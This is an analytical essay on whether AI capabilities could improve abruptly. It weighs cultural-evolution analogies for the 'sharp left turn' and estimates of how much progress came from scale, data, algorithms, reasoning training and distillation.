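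Kulveit also objects that culture may have been more than a wider channel. He suggests that the important event came when ideas began to spread from person to person faster than people forgot them. This started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas varied and competed, and it ran much faster than the evolution of genes. This resembles the reactor, because an idea spreads if each person who holds it passes it to more than one new person on average, and otherwise dies out.

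Symbolic language might have started such a process without brains becoming able to take in more information. Kulveit compares it to plugging modems into an old telephone line, where they use much more of the wire's capacity than a voice call does. He also imagines a world where repeating one specific string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes a person far more successful. People there could have had ample capacity to copy the string long before anyone found it, and progress would have jumped when someone did.

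If culture only let people pass on more of what they learned, we can ask how much learning AI systems currently lose, and Pope argues that they lose little during training. But if culture began when people stumbled on the right way to encode what they knew, AI systems might find something similar at any time, and measuring how much learning they lose would give no warning.

Evidence from people alive today can't easily settle which account is right. Children are extraordinarily good at learning from others, but that ability has evolved for thousands of generations in societies that already had culture, so it may be a result of the change rather than its cause. Kulveit notes that, similarly, chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves, but nobody would conclude that dogs came about because their ancestors were unusually harmless. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a later summary of the debate,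 also notes that there is no agreement on whether the decisive innovation was language, accurate imitation or a new social structure.

### Can one case count as evidence?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues that Pope's two exceptions are very similar to culture. AI systems that help with AI research are working out how to train other AI systems, much as people work out how to teach each other. AI systems that look for useful training data are doing what adults do when they prepare lessons for children. Mowshowitz sees no reason why these processes couldn't speed up progress by orders of magnitude, especially if many copies of a capable AI researcher could work at once and at computer speed.

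Mowshowitz points out that even if AI takes over research gradually, one task after another, the change could still look sudden. Farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries, so a transition of a few years would be abrupt by comparison. This is a fair point about speed, but such a transition could be a "fast continuous takeoff" with no discontinuity.

Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that human evolution provides no evidence about AI progress. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely cite that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI, so it is inconsistent to dismiss the fact that it developed suddenly.

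Soares thinks some general feature of powerful learning systems makes their abilities jump. Pope replied that the human jump supports this only if it would have been unlikely without that feature. He thinks the start of culture made the jump nearly certain with or without it.

Suppose we initially give the general feature a 20% chance of being real, and assume it would certainly have produced a human jump. If a jump had only a 1% chance without the feature, seeing one should raise our estimate from 20% to 96%. If that chance was 50%, our estimate should rise to 33%, and if a jump was certain either way, it should stay at 20%. So the human case is worthless as evidence only if we are sure that lost learning explains it, and Kulveit's objections are good reasons not to be sure. But they don't justify an estimate close to 96%, because most of the rival explanations also involve something peculiar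 to human history.

Lukas Gloor, a researcher who accepts much of Pope's account of humans, draws a different conclusion from it. Early humans had to build up their culture slowly, but an AI system has a huge stock of it available at once. If there is a level of understanding above which a reader can tell good ideas from bad ones and combine them, an AI that reached this level could suddenly get much more out of everything it had already read. The stock of culture would then be an overhang, and the AI could gain more than early humans did.

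Gloor imagines giving copies of his 12-year-old mind 1,000 years to read the internet. He doubts they would produce much of value. Copies of his 19-year-old mind might also fail, but he thinks there is some chance they would be extremely productive, because they could plan their own learning and divide the work sensibly.

A commenter replied that many people of ordinary ability understand the value of scientific reasoning and try hard to use it, but this doesn't make them superhuman. Developers can also use today's models to pick out good training data for the next ones, which would spread the gain over several generations of models. Another possible limit is that people have shaped culture to be learnable by people, so an AI might absorb it very quickly and then slow down once it reached the edge of what humans know. Gloor's idea is closest to the scale-first reading of the claim, since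 in his account the information is already available and the learner gets better at using it.

### Is one large learner cheaper than many small ones?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, finds the Cultural Brain Hypothesis fairly convincing as an account of humans but doubts that it applies to AI. In that model, the penalty for a larger brain rises as the square of its size. This makes it hard for one animal to learn a lot by itself and favors spreading the work over many brains that learn from one another. Shah argues that the cost of computation rises only in proportion to the amount used, which removes the reason for spreading the work.

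If there are 100 lessons to discover, one learner could discover all of them. Or 100 learners could each spend three units of capacity, one to discover a different lesson and two to learn from the others.

| | Cost in proportion to size | Cost rising as the square of size |
|---|---|---|
| One learner with 100 units | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 learners with 3 units each | 300 | 900 |

Sharing cuts costs by a factor of about eleven if they rise quadratically, but triples them if they rise linearly. Shah accepts that AI systems gain a great deal by learning from humans, but thinks this can only bring them up to the human level. To go further, they have to discover things for themselves, and a single large learner would then be the better choice.

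The example overstates the group's advantage, because two units of capacity can't hold 99 other lessons unless the lessons compress extremely well. Each learner therefore has to specialise or look things up. Human societies do both, with experts and books.

Shah's assumption about costs is also only roughly true of AI. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, training on one token takes about 6 operations per weight, so training a model ten times the size on the same data takes ten times the computation. Developers usually increase the data in proportion to the model, so a model ten times the size needs about 100 times the computation. Larger models learn more from each token, and developers get better results from one large model than from many small, separate ones. But this comparison doesn't show how well many models would do if they could pool what they learned.

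The case for sharing is stronger for what a model learns in use. In a standard transformer, the model compares each token in its context with every earlier one, so a context twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. These comparisons are only part of the total computation, but their share grows with the context. Several agents that each read a short context and pass on brief notes can therefore use less computation than one agent that reads everything, as long as the notes keep the important points.

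Shah's calculation adds up costs but ignores how long the learning takes, which also matters. Suppose there are a million lessons that each take an hour of real experience, such as talking to a customer or waiting for an experiment. One learner would need about 114 years, while 1,000 copies would need six weeks. The total experience is the same, but only the copies could finish in time to be useful, and only if they can combine their lessons. Thousands of chips already pool their updates within a single training run, so the new part would be pooling experience from the outside world.

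A shortage of data would also make it more attractive for copies of a model to share what they learn. Once a model has learned most of what it can from existing text, extra computation is less useful without new experience, and many copies can gather more experience than one. But if each copy's lessons stay in its own context, the next model gets none of them.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a series of learners could outperform a single learner with the same amount of experience. They used small agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. In one task, the agents had to discover a fixed sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, they had to visit coloured goals in the right order on a 7 × 7 grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, they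 had to find a short route between cities when some of the locations were hidden.

In one version of the experiment, each generation started training from random weights but could watch an agent from the previous generation. The chance of seeing that agent fell steadily to zero, so the learners eventually had to do the task alone. On the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation did better than an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations. On the route task this took two generations, and later generations improved little.

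Shah's calculation would not predict this, because the single learner had just as much experience. Cook and colleagues explain that the single learner settled on its early habits and stopped improving, whereas each new generation made a fresh start with a good example to follow. Resetting the last two layers of a single agent's network, which involves no social learning, gave part of the same benefit, but using both methods together worked best. The researchers also chose the best agent of each generation as the example for the next, a kind of selection that an agent learning alone doesn't have.

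In a second version, the weights stayed fixed and the agents accumulated knowledge only in their short-term memory. Successive generations again did better than a single long lifetime on all three tasks. On the digit task, they accumulated less if their demonstrators during training had been too accurate, because they relied on copying and explored too little. In Joseph Henrich's model, too, skill improves only if there is some variation between learners. The agents were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the results show that giving all the experience to one learner isn't always best, but not how much a large language model would gain from successive generations.

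### Which premises has AI development tested?

Pope doubted that tuning GPT-4 took as much computation in total as its final training run, let alone many times more. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs made up a small share of research computing costs at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so they may account for a smaller share of the operations than of the cost.

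Developers therefore discard more trained models than Pope supposed, which makes AI development look a little more like evolution. But they keep the conclusions of their experiments and use them to design the next model. Even if experiments use ten times as much computation as final runs, and all of it could go into the final model, the gain would be about elevenfold. The estimate for humans was 100,000-fold, so this part of Pope's argument still holds.

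His premise that each leading model uses far more training computation than the last has had at least one exception: GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's total computation for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher. When a new model uses less computation than an old one, reusing the old one's training could more than double the computation behind the new one. That gain would be valuable, but modest compared with the start of human culture.

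A more serious gap in the argument is what happens after information reaches a learner. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, noted in a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a group of mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could also keep improving in this way, but the language models of 2023 could not.

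A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), argued that cumulative progress has three parts: producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further on those. Pope had dealt mainly with the first. AlphaZero could select good moves because the rules of chess determine who has won, and in formal mathematics a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid. People also make progress in fields without such a check, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and their judgment improves with practice. Byrnes thought the AI models of the time couldn't yet do all three to any significant degree.

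Mathematics is unusually well suited to selecting ideas, because developers can train models on large numbers of problems whose answers they can verify. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of how well selection would work in business or philosophy.

Building on earlier successes is a separate difficulty for AI models, even in mathematics. A mathematician who proves a theorem remembers how they did it and approaches the next problem differently, but a model with fixed weights doesn't unless someone saves the method and puts it into a later context or trains a later model on it.

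Pope's first route to a fast takeoff, in which AI speeds up AI research, has some early support. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled by November 2026, which is the kind of change Pope described. The estimate doesn't separate the contribution of AI systems doing research from that of money, chips or people.

The clearest remaining parallel with animals is in how people use models after training. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the information carried over. It didn't, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. Pope's calculation omits this loss because it counts only the computation used in training. Most conversations probably contain little that would help a model elsewhere, but people now hold so many that, by Pope's reasoning, even one useful part in 10,000 could add up to a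 great deal.

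## How much of AI's recent progress came from scale?

Language models have improved because developers have trained them with more and more computation and have also found better methods. To compare the two contributions in a common unit, most researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the benefit of some other improvement.

Suppose a new method removes 10% of a model's error above the floor. If the exponent in the scaling formula is 0.15, doubling the computation would have the same effect, so the method's compute-equivalent gain is 2. If the exponent is 0.05, matching the method would take about eight times the computation, so the gain is about 8. By this measure, the same method looks more valuable when extra computation reduces error more slowly.

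### Computation and methods up to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling formula that treats better methods as equivalent to extra weights and extra data, with this effect growing by a constant percentage each year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

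This rate implies that better methods from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as about 22,000 times more computation. Actual training computation grew about a millionfold. Multiplied together, the two gains make a factor of 22 billion, and computation accounts for 58% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be added. In the earlier example of a system that improves from 10 to 40, scale adds 2 points if it comes first and 27 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 14.5. The new mode gets the other 15.5. These values are a reasonable way to share credit, but they don't show that neither factor achieves much alone. For language models, Ho and colleagues credited scale with 60–95% of the improvement and methods with 5–40%.

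These estimates have a serious weakness because the companies with the most computation often have the best methods too, which makes their effects hard to separate in historical data. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress in methods by about a factor of ten.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without particular modern components and found that most components gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, an older design, but the components together achieved only a 7.9-fold advantage.

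Much larger gains appeared when they compared designs at different scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
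| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

Most of the gain came from two changes whose value grows with scale. A developer who adopted the transformer and then only trained larger models each year would have seen its advantage over the LSTM keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token. As these models get larger, they seem to become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they remain only twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

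The table depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Ho, points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 budgets were more than 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the result.

The transformer is also hard to classify. An LSTM compresses what it has read into a fixed-size running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token. The transformer can therefore keep information that an LSTM might lose, which resembles a new way of passing on information. But none of that information reaches another model or person, and the benefit was modest until developers used far more computation. If we count the transformer as a new way of passing on information, it fits the scale-first reading best.

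### Was it better data?

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. The distinction matters because human knowledge reaches a model mainly through its training data. Beren Millidge attributed most of the gains to data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

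For each year from 2019 to 2025, researchers chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain. Doing both gave about a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

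The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to select the pages most likely to improve a model. The newer method copies human knowledge better through an existing channel, so it supports the idea that transmission affects the rate of progress, but it isn't a new mode of transmission.

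The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful and may do worse if developers filter out too much. They also think that measuring recipes by efficiency undervalues them, because many innovations make it possible to use more computation by keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

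Ho's best guess in 2026 was that better software, including data and all stages of training, cuts the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He doubts that algorithms alone could do this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are broadly similar. Better data and a few designs whose advantage grows with scale may explain much of that gain, though Ho isn't sure their effects are large enough.

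### What can developers gain without retraining?

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five ways to do this: tools, prompting, software that organises a model's work, choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. Most of the techniques it surveyed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Further training to use such a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

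We can translate these gains into years of progress. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an improvement equivalent to 5 times more training computation puts a developer one year ahead, and one equivalent to 20 times more puts it slightly less than two years ahead. A ten-year jump would require a factor of almost ten million. Tools and prompting have improved models for very little money, but no single technique in the review comes close to a ten-year jump.

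Davidson and colleagues did not run experiments, and the gains they report apply to particular tasks. A web browser helps a lot with finding recent facts but little with playing chess. A fivefold gain on one benchmark therefore can't be multiplied by a fivefold gain on another.

Newer measurements rarely isolate the effect of the harness. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated the harness of its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the two changes together let the agent finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one. Gains from later training are also hard to convert into an equivalent amount of computation, because companies publish little about how much they spend on that training.

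### When did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, out of more than three dozen. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. This estimated speed-up began five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared in September 2024.

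Individual models' scores help explain the early date. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. The best score for a model without reasoning then rose 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The average gain of 6 points a year for such models therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year nearly as fast as the later trend for reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so there may have been more progress in the first year than there appears to be. Still, progress had probably begun to recover before reasoning models arrived.

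Reasoning models then added a separate jump. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, released a few weeks earlier. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, and the reasoning version scored about 6 points higher. A gain of 6 or 7 points is roughly a year of progress at the old rate, so the jump was clear but much smaller than a ten-year discontinuity.

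METR measures AI progress by timing skilled people on software tasks and estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original data, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR later added longer tasks, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* concludes from the new data that the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months, almost twice the old pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

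Some results have been well ahead of forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. But few of the test tasks are that long, and METR often has to guess how long they would take a person. Even for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate of 4.9 hours has a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In early October 2026, METR's public page listed no update since May, so it did not cover the newest models.

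The index and the time horizon aren't fully independent evidence, because both rely heavily on tasks whose answers software can check. Developers have concentrated on improving models at such tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere. It also notes that several changes arrived along with reasoning models, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

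The index's growth may have sped up again in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Adding 14 points a year to Claude Fable 5's June score of 162 gives about 168 by November, so Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of trend. One or two high scores can't show whether the slope has changed. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, so the higher scores aren't evidence of a new way of passing on information either.

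### Are reasoning models a new mode or more computation?

A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers. A partial result computed in the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Written steps preserve information that the model would otherwise lose, and let it work on a problem for longer than one pass allows. But each extra token requires another pass through the model, so longer reasoning always uses more computation.

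In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google ran something close to the four-way test that can separate mode from scale. They gave PaLM models school mathematics problems along with a few solved examples, which showed either only the answers or the steps as well.

| | 8 billion weights | 62 billion weights | 540 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 5% correct | 10% | 18% |
| Write the steps first | 4% | 30% | 57% |

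Writing out the steps slightly lowered the smallest model's score but more than tripled the largest model's. Scale alone added 13 percentage points and written steps alone subtracted 1, but together they added 52. This is strong evidence for the scale-first reading, at least for this task, because having a new place to store intermediate work didn't help a model that couldn't produce sensible steps.

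Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation was enough by itself. When models wrote a row of dots before the answer instead of reasoning, they were about as accurate as when they answered at once. Accuracy also stayed low when the reasoning steps came after the answer, where they could no longer influence it. The content of the steps therefore mattered, but these models had never learned to use dots. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers with special training can solve some artificial problems using meaningless filler tokens, so extra computation alone sometimes helps.

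When the same model reasons at different lengths, its scores on hard mathematics problems rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles. Models without reasoning training write far fewer tokens and score only slightly below what this trend predicts for that length. This suggests that much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from getting models to use more computation productively, and a smaller part comes from better reasoning at a given length.

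More recent models have improved while using fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks in the Codex harness. Astra scored 2 points higher with a third of the tokens, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra, so it may use more computation for each one, but price is only a rough guide.

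Reasoning training itself probably needed scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten will produce about a hundred successes, while one that succeeds one time in a million will almost certainly produce none. Millidge argues that this training began to work partly because ordinary models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Ho likewise thinks it would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

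Larger models without reasoning also kept improving. GPT-4.5 scored about 9 points more on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4o had nine months earlier, but many observers found it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* by the news site Transformer. Two months before GPT-4.5, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 5 points higher. Ho and a colleague, Arden Berg, estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training computation. Training computation usually grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 17 months, but reasoning models cost more for every answer.

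### Did computing power speed up too?

Growth in sales of AI computing power slowed just as AI capabilities began to improve faster. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If more computing power caused the faster progress after 2024, we might expect its growth to have sped up as well.

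Chip sales are a poor measure of how much computation developers use to train leading models. Companies need time to install chips, so some of the computing power sold in 2023 probably went into models released in 2024 and 2025. Chips also keep working for years, so the total stock can grow quickly even when sales growth slows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that leading AI companies use only part of the world's supply. They divide their share between experiments, training and answering users' requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a project to estimate the size of each portion.

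Li shows in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its chips' basic arithmetic speed, so the choice of measure matters even for running models.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Juniewicz and You |
| Arithmetic capacity of all AI chips | 2.6-fold | Latest year measured | Li |
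| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Latest year measured | Li |
| OpenAI's computing power | About fourfold | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computation used to train leading language models | About fivefold | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |

None of these measures grew fast enough to explain the acceleration by itself. Suppose that each doubling of training computation raises index scores by the same number of points, and that fivefold annual growth produced the old pace of 8 points a year. Computation would then have to grow about twentyfold a year to produce a pace of 15 points.

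However, computation for reinforcement learning could grow that fast for a while because it started low. A developer that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that part a hundredfold while only doubling the total, but it can't do so twice. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. Continued fast progress after that would suggest that better methods or AI's own contribution to research had become more important. Claude Fable 5.2's high score is weak evidence against a slowdown in 2026.

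METR's assessment of Anthropic also found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data for the next twelve months. That judgment is hard for outsiders to check because, as Globaia notes, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

A steady fall in prediction error could still produce sudden gains in ability. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed many abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them "emergent". Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, almost always failed to add three-digit numbers, while the largest usually succeeded. If such gains are real jumps, they count against the strict reading of the claim, because scale produced them without any new way of passing on information.

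In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy for each token | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
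| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy for each token could improve steadily from 50% to 80% while the score on whole answers stayed close to zero. That score would then rise sharply, even though nothing unusual had happened inside the model. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, since a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of benchmarks appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for coming close. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement was much smoother.

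A model can become much more useful suddenly even if its underlying accuracy improves gradually, because users often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, and a program with one serious bug may not run. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an agent can finish half the time, also depends on getting the whole task right. If an agent makes mistakes that make it fail the task at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles its time horizon.

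Some sudden changes in performance still appear when tests give partial credit. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had reached the same prediction error, and found that they performed about equally well on a range of tests. On some of these tests, even with this scoring, models did no better than guessing until their error fell below a certain point, and then began to improve. Size mattered mainly because larger models reached that point more easily.

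In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found a short period in the training of small transformers when the models became much better at using their context. At the same time, the models developed a mechanism called an induction head, and the curve of their prediction error showed a small bump. If the sequence AB appears early in a text and A appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier A and predicts that B will come next. Continued training gave the models this better way to carry information forward from earlier in a text, without any change to the training method.

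This change happens early in training, so it doesn't appear as a jump between one released model and the next. If computation grows fivefold a year, even an ability that goes from almost absent to reliable over a tenfold increase would take about 17 months to develop. It would look sudden to someone who tested only the models at either end. Across the three sizes of PaLM, for instance, the benefit of written steps grew with the model, but a comparison of only the smallest and largest would make the steps seem to switch from useless to very useful.

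## What does a model gain when other models teach it?

Large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but developers increasingly also train them on the output of other models. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. Distillation clearly spreads abilities from one model to others, but the claim about jumps depends more on whether it can also produce a student better than all its teachers.

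### How does one model teach another?

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers a large number of questions and the student trains on the answers as if people had written them. This works even if the student's developer can see only the teacher's text. But the text leaves out most of what the teacher computed. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible token. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 9% of the time. A single answer gives only one city, so the student would need dozens of answers to learn that Sydney is a common mistake and Paris isn't. If the student can train on the probabilities themselves, it gets this information from a single example.

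Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares both methods to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but a novice will rarely reach the same positions. Similarly, a student model that makes an early mistake in a long solution ends up in a situation the teacher's answers never covered, and its errors build up. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the student practises on its own attempts, but it usually provides only one grade per attempt, like playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won.

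On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher then reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training makes the student less likely to repeat tokens that the teacher considers improbable. The penalty for each token is

ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is 3.9. If both give it 50%, there is no penalty. Each token is graded this way, so a 5,000-token attempt receives 5,000 grades instead of one.

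Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treats the question as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The words that begin the mistaken reasoning get the heaviest penalties, while the final wrong answer gets almost none because it follows predictably from what came before.

### How much cheaper is it to learn from a teacher?

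Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, applying both to the same model with 8 billion weights. *RLiD* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a smaller model learning to play text games. Its student first trained on the teacher's successful games, then practised briefly by itself. Compute is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

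| Task | Source | Student's own reinforcement learning | Learning from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 67.6% for 17,920 GPU-hours | 74.4% for 1,800 |
| Household tasks in a text game | *RLiD* | 80–86% for 11–14 GPU-hours | 99–100% for 2.1–2.6 |
| Number puzzles | *RLiD* | 57.9% for 2.7 GPU-hours | 70.2% for 2.6 |

Having the teacher grade each attempt takes little extra computation. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) even found that training steps became faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student learned to write shorter answers, as its teacher did.

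But the table leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that producing the teacher took about 1,243 GPU-hours and teaching one student took about 57. The student scored 14.0, compared with 10.2 for a model trained with reinforcement learning on 18% more tokens.

We can use these numbers to see what happens when many students share a teacher, assuming each student would otherwise need as much reinforcement learning as the teacher did.

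| Number of students | All learn separately (GPU-hours) | One teacher, then distillation (GPU-hours) | Shared cost per student (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,243 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 2,486 | 1,357 | 679 |
| 10 | 12,430 | 1,813 | 181 |
| 100 | 124,300 | 6,943 | 69 |

With one student, distillation takes slightly more compute than learning directly. It takes less with two students and 18 times less with a hundred. The saving cannot exceed a factor of about 22, because each student still needs its own 57 GPU-hours.

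*Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) compressed what an agent needs to learn about the video game *Centipede* into a tiny set of training examples. Making this set took more computation than ordinary training, but each new agent then needed only 0.18 seconds of training instead of 54 minutes. The method failed on harder games such as *Space Invaders*, where its agents scored 284, compared with 1,508 for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

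Distillation can also replace a model's main training on text, though here the savings are less certain. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. A simplified version of their cost formula is

6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The three terms are the operations needed to train the student, produce the teacher's probabilities, and train the teacher. If a student with 1 billion weights trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens, the terms are 0.6 × 10²¹, 2 × 10²¹ and 12 × 10²¹, for a total of 14.6 × 10²¹ operations. If 100 such students reuse the same teacher and stored probabilities, the total per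 student falls to 0.74 × 10²¹.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who has no teacher and wants only one student always does better to use the whole budget to train that student directly. Even if the teacher requires no extra computation, direct training matches distillation once the student has enough data and computation. Distillation therefore helps most when computation is limited and a good teacher already exists, as is usually the case for a company that wants cheap versions of its best model.

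### Does teaching raise the best model?

Thinking Machines Lab explains the savings by describing reinforcement learning as a search, in which a model spends most of its computation trying out strategies. A student can learn the successful strategy without repeating the search, but some model still has to find it first. Distillation can produce a jump for a small model, and that jump would show clearly on a graph of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. It would not change a graph of the best score if the teacher already had the highest score.

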